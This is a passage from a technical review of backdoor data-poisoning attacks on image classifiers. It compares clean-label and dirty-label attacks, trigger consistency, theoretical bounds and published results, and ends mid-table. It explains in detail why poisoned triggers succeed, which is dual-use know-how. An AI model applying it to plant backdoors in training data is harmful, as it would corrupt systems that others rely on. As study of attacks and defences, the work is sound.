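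They argue that ε must be the cause, because λ and τ don't depend on the images. This is doubtful for τ, since c3 compares the trigger alone with the trigger on an image. They also measured ε for existing attacks, but the results only partly support their explanation, and something other than ε must also have affected success. On ten classes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, ε rose from 0.33 on natural images to 0.45 on generated ones. On a data set of pets it barely changed, from 0.29 to 0.30, yet all six attacks they compared became less successful, and COMBAT fell from 18.1% to 4.4%. Their own attack succeeded 72% of the time on the ImageNet classes, compared with 41% for the best existing attack, even though its ε of 0.38 was worse than the 0.33 for existing attacks on natural images.

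Another result shows how far the bound is from practice. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Checkerboard*, report a success rate of 95.72% on CIFAR-10 after poisoning only 20 correctly labelled training images, 0.04% of the training set. They define the attack's goal on images from outside the target class. For 20 images, the square-root term alone would allow a failure rate of 86%. They chose their pattern without using a clean network, so they didn't design it to satisfy c1, although it may do so anyway. They treat whether a network will learn the pattern as a separate question from which pattern to choose. They expect the answer to depend on the amount of poison and the course of training, and they settle it by experiment.

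Peinemann and colleagues derive transfer across classes from the training procedure. In the linear classifiers they study, each example that the classifier hasn't yet fitted well adds a multiple of itself to the weights. A single poisoned example therefore has a lasting effect on the weights if its norm is large enough and it is nearly perpendicular to the clean data. Adding a vector in the same direction to a test image then raises the image's score for the attacker's class, whatever the image shows. They prove a similar result for networks with several layers. In their experiments, one poisoned example made the classifiers give the attacker's label to every test image with the trigger, although on CIFAR-10 the test trigger's norm was about four times that of the largest-norm clean image.

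That proof doesn't require any condition like c3, but it lets the attacker choose the label of the poisoned example, which is not a correctly labelled photograph. The exact theories in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* and *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* also calculate what training does with a trigger, again for false labels. None of these results shows that ordinary training on correctly labelled images will produce a deep network that satisfies c3.

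## How alike must the trigger be from one image to the next?

The theorem by Yu and colleagues gives its best guarantee when every image gets the same trigger. Their experiments show that an identical trigger is neither enough nor strictly necessary for a clean-label attack. One fixed pattern of random noise had almost no effect at one strength but nearly always worked at twice that strength. Noise that varied between images also usually worked once it was strong enough. These results are easier to understand if we compare triggers by their effect inside the network as well as by their pixels.

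### Three measures of similarity

One measure is the ratio λ from condition c2, which compares how often each pattern appears in different classes.

Another measure, k, is the largest distance between the triggers of any two images. Each trigger is a list of the amounts the attacker adds to the pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance between two triggers is the square root of the sum of their squared differences.

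Either measure can be small when the other is large. Suppose the attacker adds a red or green 3-by-3-pixel square, with the same odds in every class. Then λ is 1, but k is √18, or about 4.2. Now suppose every airplane gets the same square, and every dog gets that square with one colour value raised by 1 out of 255. Then k is only about 0.004, but no finite λ satisfies c2, because the dogs' exact pattern never appears on an airplane.

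Both measures also depend on the change to the image, not on how the result looks. Pasting a white square over a dark corner adds more to the pixel values than pasting it over a bright one, so the two changes count as different triggers. The corner square has λ = 1 and k = 0 only if the attacker adds the same amounts to every image.

The third measure is closeness in the network's internal representation, the values in one of its hidden layers. Two triggers are close if images that carry them produce similar hidden values, even if the triggers' pixels have little in common. The drawback is that this measure depends on the trained network, so it can't be calculated from the triggers alone.

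### What pixel distance guarantees

Yu and colleagues use k to define a "simple feature recognition space", a family of functions that respond to a shortcut in any image, not just in the images that carried it during training.

The definition starts with a set of images, some of which the attacker has chosen to poison with a shortcut. Once those images carry the trigger, a linear rule can separate them from the rest, by a gap that depends on a number η₁ between 0 and 0.5. Now take any function h in the family that is at least 1 − η₁ on every poisoned image and at most η₁ on every other image. The family has the property, with constant c, if the following always holds for the trigger v of any poisoned image and for any image x in the set:

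- h(x + v) − h(x) ≥ c(1 − 2η₁ − k)
- h(v) ≥ c(1 − 2η₁ − k)

Adding the trigger to any image therefore raises h by at least this amount, and h is at least this large on the trigger alone. Yu and colleagues apply the definition to backdoors by taking h to be the learned difference Δ.

With c = 1 and η₁ = 0.1, the guaranteed effect is 0.8 − k. The middle column of the table shows how small these distances are when the difference is spread evenly over all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image.

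| Largest distance k | Difference per colour value, out of 255 | Guaranteed effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.8 | 3.7 | None |

For comparison, two unrelated noise patterns that each raise or lower every colour value by 16 levels are about 4.9 apart, and the definition guarantees nothing for such a pair.

### Why it holds for linear functions

Let h(x) = w·x, where the weight vector w has length 1. By the same argument as for a linear Δ, some poisoned image's trigger must contribute at least 1 − 2η₁. Any other image's trigger differs from this one by a vector of length at most k, whose inner product with w is also at most k in size, so every trigger contributes at least 1 − 2η₁ − k. This contribution doesn't depend on the host image, so the property holds with c = 1.

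The bound allows for the worst case, in which the difference between two triggers points directly against w. Most differences would do much less harm. In 3,072 dimensions, a random difference of length 0.8 typically changes the trigger's contribution by only about 0.014. Two triggers can therefore be far apart in pixels and still have nearly the same effect on a linear classifier, as long as their components along w are similar.

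For the increasing functions that Yu and colleagues' proof also covers, c is the smallest slope, because the trigger changes the output little where the function is nearly flat. This is a problem for classifiers that output probabilities, since their outputs flatten out near 0 and 1.

They assume, but do not prove, that ordinary training produces deep networks with this property. They base the assumption on earlier research in which networks trained on data full of shortcut noise learned to classify the noise by itself, and adding the noise to other images changed the networks' output.

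The guarantee also weakens when each image gets its own trigger, because the definition only covers moving a poisoned image's trigger onto other images. To allow for the difference, the general proof subtracts another 4Lk, where L is the most that a network's output can change per unit of pixel distance. If L is 1, the guaranteed effect in the example falls from 0.8 − k to 0.8 − 5k, which reaches zero at k = 0.16.

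Suppose a trigger has two versions, equally common in every class, that differ by one level out of 255 in a single colour value. With ten equally common classes, c = 1 and L = 1, that difference alone adds about 86 percentage points to the bound on the failure rate. We can therefore learn almost nothing from the theorem about triggers that vary, and have to look at experiments.

### Identical and image-specific triggers on CIFAR-10

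Yu and colleagues compared six kinds of trigger in clean-label attacks that poisoned 1% of the whole CIFAR-10 training set. They didn't calculate λ or k, but they used two other measures as proxies for c1 and c3:

- Hiding loss is the loss of a cleanly trained ResNet-18 on images with the trigger. A high value means that the trigger hides the true class well, as c1 requires.
- Separation loss is the lowest loss that a two-layer network reaches when it learns to tell triggered images from clean ones. A low value means that the trigger is close to being a shortcut, which should help with c3. Guessing would give about 1.39.

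The table shows both measures for the ResNet-18 experiments, along with attack success for ResNet-18 and VGG16. Strength is the largest change to any colour value, out of 255, except for the trigger that turns a fixed set of pixels black. The success rates are averages over three runs and include target-class images, so a network unaffected by the trigger would score about 10%.

| Trigger | Strength | Hiding loss | Separation loss | Success, ResNet-18 | Success, VGG16 |
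|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise, identical on every image | 16 | 2.40 | 0.014 | 12% | 16% |
| | 32 | 6.28 | 0.0001 | 99% | 98% |
| Black pixels, in the same places on every image | 200 pixels | 3.87 | 0.004 | 59% | 76% |
| | 300 pixels | 6.33 | 0.003 | 94% | 92% |
| Adversarial noise, identical on every image | 16 | 2.92 | 0.002 | 51% | 63% |
| | 32 | 15.45 | 0.0001 | 92% | 93% |
| Adversarial noise, specific to each image | 16 | 8.92 | 1.27 | 22% | 44% |
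| | 32 | 16.38 | 0.35 | 80% | 84% |
| Shortcut noise, similar across images | 16 | 1.19 | 0.0001 | 30% | 33% |
| | 32 | 4.22 | 0.00001 | 93% | 91% |
| Combined adversarial and shortcut noise | 16 | 6.53 | 0.001 | 93% | 91% |
| | 32 | 14.65 | 0.0001 | 99% | 99% |

Adversarial noise is a small change designed to make a trained classifier give the wrong answer. Shortcut noise is designed to be easy for a network to learn.

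Making the trigger identical on every image isn't enough. At strength 16, the random noise was perfectly consistent (λ = 1 and k = 0), but its success rate on ResNet-18 was 12%. If nearly all the triggered airplanes were still classified as airplanes, the trigger worked on only about 2% of the other images. Doubling the strength left the consistency unchanged but raised the overall success rate to 99%. The stronger noise hid the true class better and was also easier to separate.

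The trigger's pixels don't strictly need to be similar from one image to the next. The image-specific adversarial noise at strength 32 succeeded 80% of the time on ResNet-18, or roughly 78% of the time on images from other classes. Two patterns of this strength can be up to 13.9 apart, far beyond the range in which k gives any guarantee. The black pixels are another example. They look the same on every image, but the pixels they replace vary, so the changes needed to turn 300 pixels black can be up to 30 apart. The attack still succeeded 94% of the time.

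Varying the pattern did seem to make the trigger less effective. At strength 16, image-specific noise hid the true class better than any other trigger, but it succeeded only 22% of the time. Its separation loss of 1.27 was barely better than guessing, so the small network detected little that the patterns had in common. At strength 32 the loss fell to 0.35, so the patterns must have shared some property that even a two-layer network could detect, although they still differed from image to image.

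Being easy to separate isn't enough either. At strength 16, the shortcut noise had a separation loss of almost zero, but it hid the true class poorly and succeeded only 30% of the time. The combined trigger did well on both measures and succeeded 93% of the time at the same strength, even though its patterns were alike mainly in one corner of the image.

Yu and colleagues conclude that good scores on the other two measures can make up for a trigger's poor similarity across images. The results support this but can't show how much each factor contributes, because increasing the strength improved both proxies for every kind of trigger, and no two triggers in the comparison differ only in similarity. The two proxies also don't predict success exactly. At strength 32, the identical adversarial noise had a much higher hiding loss than the random noise and the same separation loss, but was slightly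 less successful. The network also matters, since the weaker image-specific noise worked twice as often on VGG16 as on ResNet-18.

### Different pixels, same learned feature

Some attackers vary the trigger from image to image because many defences look for one repeated pattern. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduced an attack now known as ISSBA. It uses a neural network, called an encoder, to hide the same short text string in every poisoned image as faint noise that depends on the image.

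A dirty-label attack on ResNet-18 used a trigger whose pixels differed from image to image, with 10% of the whole training set poisoned. In separate tasks, it succeeded 99.5% of the time on photographs from 200 ImageNet classes and 100% of the time on the faces of 100 people. With so many classes, including or excluding the target class changes the success rate by at most about one percentage point. A dirty-label trigger can therefore work on new images without having the same pixels on each.

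To find out whether each image needed its own noise, they added noise that the encoder had made for a different test image. Success fell to 23.3% on the photographs but only to 98.1% on the faces. They suggest that faces are so alike that noise made for one also works on another. On the photographs, it seems the noise usually had to be made for the image it was added to in order to work.

The subject of the host image hardly mattered, however. When the encoder made noise for photographs from a separate collection, the attack succeeded at least 99.9% of the time. It did equally well on images made of random pixels, which have no class features. The network must therefore have learned something that the encoder leaves in almost any image. The experiment doesn't show whether this is the hidden string or some side effect of hiding it.

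*UMD* (2023), a method for detecting backdoored models, relies on the same idea. It treats a sample-specific trigger as a single embedding rule that changes different images in different ways. For WaNet, that rule is the warp. *UMD* approximates the warp with one vector, added to the hidden values after the first of the four main blocks of a ResNet-18. It searches for the shortest vector that makes the model classify most images of one class as another.

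This approximation was good enough to identify networks with a WaNet backdoor and the classes involved, which suggests that warps that differ in pixels can have a similar effect inside the network. The evidence is indirect, because finding a vector that changes the predictions doesn't prove that the warp produces it.

If it does, Li and Liu's explanation of how networks learn an identical trigger might extend to WaNet. If the early layers turn different warps into nearly the same hidden vector, the poisoned images' contributions can add up in the later layers. This might also be why Liu and colleagues found that WaNet's poisoned images separated from the clean ones only later in training.

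Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, looked for a shared direction more directly. They averaged a network's hidden values over clean images and over the same images with the trigger, and took the difference between the two averages as the backdoor direction. They tested it on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a BadNets patch on 10% of the training set. They moved the hidden values of 100 clean images along this direction without adding the patch.

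The average probability of the target class started at about 7%. Moving the hidden values 60% as far as the real trigger would have moved them raised it to 90%, and moving them the full distance raised it to nearly 100%. One direction was therefore enough to reproduce the patch's effect on different host images. But the patch was identical on every image, so this test doesn't show that a sample-specific trigger also has a single direction.

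Abad and colleagues have weaker evidence for sample-specific triggers. They tested WaNet and Input-Aware, an attack in which a generator makes a different pattern for each image. In the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 networks, the original triggers succeeded 60% of the time for WaNet and 88% for Input-Aware. These rates apparently include images from the target class. For each image, they then searched for new pixel changes that would move its hidden values along the backdoor direction. These changes succeeded 100% of the time in the WaNet network and 92% in the Input-Aware one.

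However, a search that ignored the backdoor direction did just as well, with success rates of 100% and 94%. Searching separately for each image may find only ordinary adversarial noise, which can fool networks that have no backdoor. The success rates are therefore not enough to show that the new patterns work the same way as the original triggers.

### Triggers altered after training

A trigger can also change between training and use, and again the size of the pixel change doesn't reliably predict its effect. In a linear classifier, strengthening the trigger at test time always raises the target class's score, but moving it may put it on pixels where the classifier has learned almost no weight.

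In tests of deep networks on CIFAR-10 by Li, Zhai and colleagues, moving the trigger, a square in the corner of the image, by two or three pixels cut attack success by more than half, but brightening it did not reduce success. The trigger's size and opacity can matter too, according to work by Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) that Feng and colleagues discuss. The attacks that best tolerated such changes may have used several versions of the trigger in training.

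Feng and colleagues instead give a condition that can apply to any altered trigger, based on a hidden layer of the trained network. It uses four quantities:

- a is the distance between the average hidden values of images with the altered trigger and of images with the original one.
- r is the radius around the altered trigger's average that contains a share 1 − δ of the images carrying it.
- γ is the target class's lead over the next-highest class score at the original trigger's average.
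- L is the most that any class score can change per unit of distance in the hidden layer.

If the following holds, the altered trigger works on at least a share 1 − δ of images:

- a + r < γ / (2L)

An image within r of the altered trigger's average is at most a + r from the original trigger's average. Over that distance, the target class's score can fall by at most L(a + r), and another class's score can rise by at most the same amount. The target class's lead shrinks by at most 2L(a + r), which is less than γ, so the target class still has the highest score.

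For example, suppose γ = 6 and L = 1, so a + r must be below 3. If an altered trigger has a = 0.5 and 95% of its images lie within r = 2 of their average, a + r is 2.5, and the trigger works on at least 95% of images. If a is 1.5 instead, a + r is 3.5, so the trigger might still work, but the condition no longer guarantees it.

The radius r depends on how much the host image affects the hidden values. If the hidden values for triggered dog images and triggered ship images are far apart, r is large, which leaves little room for changes to the trigger. For the original trigger, a is zero, so the condition becomes a test of whether that trigger works across different host images.

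The same approach shows why a trigger still works after small enough changes. Suppose that changing the trigger's settings by an amount s moves any image's hidden values by at most Cs. The average then moves by at most Cs, and the radius grows by at most 2Cs. If the original trigger's radius is r₀, every change up to size s works on at least a share 1 − δ of images when r₀ + 3Cs < γ / (2L). The constant C can be large, so a change that looks minor might still violate this condition.

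All this assumes that training has brought the triggered images together in the hidden layer and given the target class a clear lead there. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that poisoning doesn't always do this. As with condition c3, the hardest part of the explanation is therefore an assumption about the trained network. They also don't estimate L for their networks, so their experiments test the general idea but not the inequality.

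The main test used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 in a dirty-label attack that poisoned 1% of the whole training set. Only the original trigger appeared in training. The test then measured the attack's success with several groups of altered triggers. The gap in the table is the trigger generalisation gap, which is the drop in success, in percentage points, from the original trigger to the altered ones.

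| Trigger used in testing | Attack success | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.5% | – |
| Variants designed to stay close in representation | 97.1% | 2.4 |
| Random variants within a restricted range | 75.0% | 24.5 |
| Random variants, keeping only those close in representation | 93.5% | 6.0 |
| Variants sampled evenly within bounds | 91.4% | 8.1 |
| Variants outside the restricted range | 10.1% | 89.4 |

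The main result is the 2.4-point gap for variants that stayed close in representation, though the two groups of random variants are better evidence about the cause. Keeping only the random variants close to the original in representation cut the gap from 24.5 points to 6.0, which supports the geometric explanation. But the evenly sampled variants had a gap of only 8.1 points without any check on their representation, so limiting how far the trigger itself changes may account for some of the benefit.

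The 10.1% success rate in the last row is also strange. Feng and colleagues define attack success to exclude target-class images, so a network this accurate should score only about 1% if it ignores the trigger. Either those variants still had a weak effect, or the calculation included target-class images.

Feng and colleagues tested 75 combinations of data set, network and poison fraction, and the gap for the variants designed to stay close was below 10 points in all of them. Success also remained high when they compressed, resized or partly covered the images. The corner square was far more fragile, so a backdoor's tolerance of accidental changes seems to depend heavily on the trigger.

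## Why does it matter whether the poisoned images keep their true labels?

The corner square is equally consistent whether or not the attacker relabels the images that carry it, but relabelling greatly changes what the network learns. In tests by Turner and colleagues, 75 relabelled images were enough for a working backdoor, while 1,250 correctly labelled ones usually failed. The main reason is probably that training gives most weight to images the network gets wrong. The network can get a real airplane right without the square, but it gets a dog labelled "airplane" wrong until it uses the square.

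### How hard an image pulls on the weights

Take a classifier with two classes, trained with logistic loss. An image's margin m is the amount by which the score favours the label the image carries, so it is negative when the classifier disagrees with the label. The loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)), and its slope determines how hard the image pulls on the weights:

- pull = 1 / (1 + e^m)

In Li and Liu's account of training, the error weight equals 1 minus the probability that the classifier gives to the image's label.

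Suppose the class features contribute a margin of 4 and the trigger has no weight yet. An airplane with the square and its true label has m = 4 and pulls on the trigger's weight with a strength of 0.018. A dog with the square and the label "airplane" has m = −4 and pulls with a strength of 0.982, about 55 times as hard. Strong class features therefore slow the learning of the trigger when the attacker keeps the true labels and speed it up when the attacker changes them.

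Turner and colleagues note that common loss functions give more weight to badly classified images, and other researchers have studied the same effect without any attacker. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) calls it gradient starvation: frequent features use up the gradient, so the network learns rarer ones more slowly. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives an example with points in two dimensions. After a slight shift in the points made horizontal position enough to separate the classes, the network ignored vertical position, which it had used before. In a clean-label attack, all 5,000 airplanes have airplane features and perhaps 500 have the square, so the square is starved of gradient.

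### Both attacks through training

A simplified calculation shows how this adds up over a training run. Let c be the score that the class features contribute and s the score that the trigger contributes, and suppose both are the same for every image. A poisoned image has a margin of s + c if its label is true and s − c if it is false. In a linear classifier, s grows in proportion to the pull, and the constant k covers the poison fraction and the trigger's strength:

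- labels kept: s′ = k / (1 + e^(s+c))
- labels changed: s′ = k / (1 + e^(s−c))

The attack works on a typical image from the other class once s exceeds c. If c stays at 4, s takes about 5/k to reach it when the labels are changed and about 2,930/k when they are kept, nearly 600 times as long. The ratio is far above 55 because the pull of a correctly labelled image keeps falling as the trigger gains weight. When s reaches 4, that pull is only 0.0003, while the pull of a relabelled image is still 0.5.

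At the start of training, though, c is near zero rather than 4, and s is near zero too, so every image has a pull of about 0.5 whatever its label. Even when c reaches 0.5, the pull is 0.38 for correctly labelled images and 0.62 for relabelled ones. For a short time, until the network learns the class features, it can therefore learn the trigger from correctly labelled images almost as fast as from relabelled ones.

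We can include this early phase by letting the clean images raise c at the rate r / (1 + e^c). The ratio k/r is then the trigger's initial learning speed relative to that of the class features. The table gives the trigger's score when c reaches 4.

| Initial speed k/r | Trigger score, labels kept | Trigger score, labels changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 1.7 | 7.3 |
| 10 | 3.9 | 9.6 |

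With changed labels, a trigger that starts at a tenth of the speed of the class features has caught up by then. With kept labels, it needs to start about 11 times as fast as they do. If 1% of the training set carries the trigger and every image shares the same class feature, the trigger must be about 33 times as long as the feature with kept labels, and about 3 times as long with changed labels. A slower trigger still catches up eventually with changed labels, because the relabelled images keep strengthening it, but falls further behind with kept labels.

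The calculation ignores any penalty on large weights, the poisoned images' own effect on c, and the way a deep network builds new features. It also gives every image the same margin, though real margins vary. An airplane with a margin of 0.5 produces a gradient about 21 times as large as one with a margin of 4, so a few unusual airplanes may account for most of what the network learns about the trigger in a clean-label attack.

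### The highest success a linear classifier allows

The argument doesn't depend on logistic loss. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* and *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* analyse squared loss, where an image's pull is how far its score for its label falls below 1. Both papers cover only poisoned images whose labels are changed, but the same linear model is easy to solve when the labels are kept.

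When little of the data is poisoned and the penalty on weights is negligible, the class features give a clean image an average score of h = S²/(1 + S²) in favour of its true class. A relabelled image starts at −h, so a very strong trigger ends up adding 1 + h to bring it to 1. A correctly labelled image starts at h, and the trigger ends up adding only 1 − h. At test time, the attacker has to raise an image of the source class from −h in either case. Its average score becomes 1 with changed labels but only 1 − 2h with kept ones. Dividing by the spread of the scores, S/(1 + S²), gives the highest possible success rates on source-class images:

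- labels changed: Φ((1 + S²)/S)
- labels kept: Φ((1 − S²)/S)

| Class signal S | Clean accuracy | Source images misclassified without a trigger | Highest success, labels kept | Highest success, labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% | 93% | 99.4% |
| 1 | 84% | 16% | 50% | 97.7% |
| 2 | 98% | 2.3% | 6.7% | 99.4% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 99.96% |

Clear classes thus almost rule out a clean-label attack on this classifier, although they make a dirty-label attack slightly easier once S is above about 1.2. These limits assume that the test trigger is no stronger than the training one. Turner and colleagues found that this assumption matters in deep networks too. They trained networks with faint triggers on correctly labelled images, which they had altered to be harder to classify. Wherever the faint trigger succeeded more than 20% of the time in testing, a fully visible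 one succeeded almost every time. The networks had learned the pattern, but at its training strength it was often too weak to outweigh the class features.

### A sketch of a general theory

Wang and colleagues discuss poisoned images that keep their true labels, the clean-label case, in a short appendix to their statistical analysis. Their main proof compares the ideal prediction on the poisoned data with the ideal prediction on clean data. They point out that anyone who knows how the attacker poisons the data can also work out both predictions in the clean-label case, and they suggest that error bounds would follow by the same logic. The appendix contains no theorem or experiment.

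The main proof bounds the risk on triggered images by dividing the model's risk on the whole training mixture by the poison fraction p. This works because a fraction p of that mixture consists of the same kind of images as the triggered test images. With kept labels, that fraction contains only images of the target class, so a bound for triggered dog images would need a further assumption that the appendix does not provide, such as condition c3 in the theorem by Yu and colleagues.

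Some poisoned images are correctly labelled even in the main analysis, because the attacker picks images from any class. With two equally common classes, about half of the poisoned images already belong to the target class. If the class features give each image a margin of 4 for its true class and the trigger has no weight yet, these correctly labelled images supply less than 2% of the total pull on the trigger's weight under logistic loss.

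### What else changes with the labels

In relabelled images, the trigger also conflicts with the class features. If a dog with the square is labelled "airplane", the network can fit the label only by giving the square more weight than the dog's features or by memorising the image. Across hundreds of dogs, ships and frogs, the network learns to let the square override many different class features. Correctly labelled airplanes contain no such conflict, and *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out that nothing then forces the network to use the trigger.

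False labels also work against learning the class features. In Li and Liu's analysis, this effect is negligible early in training because few images are poisoned, but it doesn't stay negligible if the network fails to learn the trigger. Suppose 500 of 50,000 images have false labels and the class features give a margin of 4. The 49,500 clean images pull towards a larger margin with a total strength of about 890, while the 500 relabelled images pull towards a smaller one with a total strength of about 491. The two balance at a margin of 4.6, where the network's confidence is 99%, equal to the share of true labels.

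Learning the trigger removes this conflict, because the relabelled images then fit their labels and training on them no longer works against the features of their true class. Li and Liu's argument about late training relies on a similar balance. No equivalent argument applies when poisoned images keep their true labels, because training on correctly labelled images never works against the features of their own class.

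Keeping the true labels can also make the network misclassify clean images of the target class. When Turner and colleagues put the trigger on all 5,000 training images of that class, the network relied on the trigger completely and misclassified the whole class when it was missing. This is gradient starvation in the other direction, because learning the trigger kept the network from learning the class features.

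Papers also differ in how much poison they use, which makes their results hard to compare. In *Wicked Oddities*, Nguyen, Ngoc-Hieu and colleagues (2024) put a BadNets patch on randomly chosen, correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images and trained a ResNet-18. Attack success was 31% with 250 images, 45% with 500 and 78% with 1,000. Their definition of attack success doesn't exclude the target class. These rates are much higher than those Turner and colleagues reported for correctly labelled images, so the label isn't the only thing that decides whether a plain patch works. The choice of target class, the exact patch and the training procedure could all contribute to the difference.

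### Comparisons with the same trigger and the same amount of poison

A fair test changes only the label. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Hide in Plain Sight*, came close to this while studying whether people could use backdoors to find out if a company had trained on their data. They added a BadNets patch to 0.1% of the whole training set, with either true or false labels. That was 25 images for the two CIFAR data sets and 50 for Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The attack aims to make the model classify images from one source class as the target class, such as cats as birds, so the success rates should not include target-class images.

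| Network | Data set | Success, labels kept | Success, labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 2.2% | 55.5% |
| | CIFAR-100 | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| | Tiny-ImageNet | 0.3% | 78.5% |
| VGG16 | CIFAR-10 | 3.0% | 7.3% |
| | CIFAR-100 | 1.1% | 3.1% |
| | Tiny-ImageNet | 0.4% | 48.3% |
| MobileNetV2 | CIFAR-10 | 1.5% | 4.6% |
| | CIFAR-100 | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| | Tiny-ImageNet | 0.3% | 1.3% |

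The attack worked better with changed labels in all nine comparisons. With kept labels, the patch had almost no effect compared with networks trained on clean data, which already assigned 0.3% to 1.3% of triggered images to the attacker's class. But the gap was large in only three comparisons, because the attack also failed with changed labels in the other six. A strong influence from each poisoned image isn't enough when there are only 25 of them.

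For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 92.3% to 88.3% when the poisoned images kept their true labels, and to 89.2% when their labels were changed. These are surprisingly large drops for 25 poisoned images in 25,000, so the clean and poisoned runs may have differed in some other way. Accuracy fell more with true labels, so there is no sign that false labels did extra harm to the class features.

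Keeping the true labels also requires more poison in other kinds of data, but the gap is smaller. *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* (2023) used tables of numbers, and its trigger set one column to a value outside the normal range. On the CovType data set, a network called TabNet needed 37 poisoned rows with changed labels and 121 with kept labels for comparable success. On two other data sets, keeping the labels required about twice the poison. One possible reason for the smaller gap is that a value that never occurs in clean data is a very strong trigger, so the network may learn it before it learns to predict the class from the other columns.

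*A clean-label graph backdoor attack method in node classification task* (2024) also found that attacks did worse in the same setting when poisoned samples kept their true labels, and attributes this to interference from the samples' own features. For text, *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) describes the same explanation as a general belief, namely that the content of a clean-label example already fits the target label.

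### Does the explanation hold up?

If the explanation is right, anything that keeps margins small during training should narrow the gap between the dirty-label and clean-label attacks. The simplest example is a penalty on large weights. If the penalty keeps the margin from the class features at 2 instead of 4, a relabelled image produces a gradient only about 7 times as large as a correctly labelled one, instead of 55 times. But the penalty also limits the trigger's weight, so the clean-label attack wouldn't necessarily improve. Cinà and colleagues found that stronger regularisation made dirty-label backdoors harder to learn, but they didn't run the clean-label comparison that would test this prediction.

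Data augmentation should also help a clean-label attack if the trigger survives it, because randomly altered images are harder to fit and so keep affecting training for longer. Turner and colleagues tested this on correctly labelled frog images, using random flips and crops. A trigger in one corner became almost useless, but one repeated in all four corners, which flips and crops can't remove, worked better with augmentation than without it. They suggest the same explanation, that a harder task encourages the network to rely on the trigger. Among these predictions, this one provides the best evidence for the explanation, although the result comes from one target class.

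Both attacks should work less well on a network that memorises its training images. Such a network can fit a relabelled dog by memorising that photograph's peculiarities, and the image then stops strengthening the link between the square and the false label. This may explain the six failed dirty-label attacks in *Hide in Plain Sight*, but without the training loss on the poisoned images we can't tell whether those networks memorised them or never fitted them. Memorisation doesn't seem to hinder the attack when there are more poisoned images. In the experiments by Cinà and colleagues, a larger network and longer training made memorising easier, and both led to more successful backdoors. A network presumably learns a pattern shared by hundreds of images faster than it learns hundreds of separate peculiarities.

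Some results don't fit so well. The average pull of triggered target-class images on a clean network is 1 − ε, where ε is the one in Yu and colleagues' condition c1. In Xiang and colleagues' tests on pets, this pull was almost the same for natural and generated images, yet attacks were much less successful with the generated ones. The pull on a finished network can't account for this drop, and it leaves out the early phase of training.

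Specially designed triggers are a bigger exception. *Narcissus* (2022) reports a clean-label attack that works on images of any class with only 0.05% of the training set poisoned. The attack in *Hide in Plain Sight* also kept the true labels, and its designed trigger succeeded 60.8% of the time on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, slightly more often than the patch did with relabelled images. That trigger was optimised to make another network output the target class, so it probably resembles features of that class and doesn't depend entirely on the poisoned images for its effect.

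The checkerboard pattern of Yang and colleagues is harder to explain, because they chose it without using any data or network. They also say that a trigger usually becomes a strong shortcut because of false labels, but their pattern worked with 20 correctly labelled images out of 50,000. In the simplified race, a trigger in so few images would have to be about 170 times as long as the class features. Deep networks must therefore be able to learn some patterns much faster than a linear classifier with fixed features would.

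## What happens when the image's own features are weakened?

If strong class features stop a network from learning the trigger on correctly labelled images, weakening those features should help the attack. Researchers have tested this by altering the poisoned images and by poisoning images that were already hard to classify. The attack's success rate usually rose, often substantially. It is less clear whether weaker features caused the increase, and some triggers work well on a few ordinary images.

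### Making correctly labelled images harder to classify

Turner and colleagues made images harder to classify before adding the trigger, but kept the changes small enough that a person would still accept the label. One method added adversarial noise, calculated on a separate network. The other used a GAN, a network that generates images, to move a picture part of the way towards another class, for example by making a frog look slightly like a horse. As a control, they added the same trigger, a square in the corner, to otherwise unchanged images of the target class. They repeated the experiment with each CIFAR-10 class as the target and excluded images of that class when calculating success rates.

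*Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks*, the 2018 version of the work by Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, provides the clearest contrast. They poisoned 75 of the 5,000 airplane images, or 0.15% of the whole training set. Without adversarial noise, the attack success rate was close to zero. With medium or strong noise, it was above 70%, but medium noise made a few images look mislabelled and strong noise visibly distorted the images. For most of their tests, they chose milder noise that, if spread evenly, would change each colour value by about 5 levels out of 255. In the 2019 version, poisoning 75 images with this mild noise gave a success rate above 50% for half of the target classes.

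They also tracked the network's loss on the altered images. In a run with 300 poisoned automobile images, it was at least as low as the loss on clean images throughout training. When they removed the trigger but left the noise, the loss stayed high, so the network was relying heavily on the trigger.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, because newer attacks need fewer images. An early repetition, reported in *HaS-Nets* (2020), a paper about a defence, found the same dependence on how far the images were altered. It tested the GAN method with 25% of the target class poisoned. With the stronger alteration and no defence, the attack succeeded 93% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 61% on Fashion-MNIST, but it failed on both with the weaker alteration.

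### Weak features or conflicting ones?

Adversarial noise worked better than the GAN, although both made images harder to classify. Turner and colleagues suggest that the GAN's images were blurry and had few clear features of any class. A network can fit such an image by giving the trigger a small weight, which isn't enough to override a sharp photograph at test time. Adversarial noise adds features of a wrong class, so the network has to learn a trigger response strong enough to outweigh them.

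To test this, they added random noise to poisoned dog images. A little noise made the attack more successful, but a lot made it ineffective. This fits their explanation, because heavy noise removes the features that the trigger would have to outweigh.

The linear classifier with squared loss gives a similar ordering. Let h again be the average score that class features give an ordinary image in favour of its true class, and suppose the features of the poisoned images contribute κh instead. Here κ is 1 for untouched images, 0 for images with no class features left, and −1 for images that look like the other class. By the same steps as before, the highest possible success rate on source-class images is

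- Φ((1 − κS²)/S)

| Class signal S | Untouched images (κ = 1) | Features erased (κ = 0) | Features of the other class (κ = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
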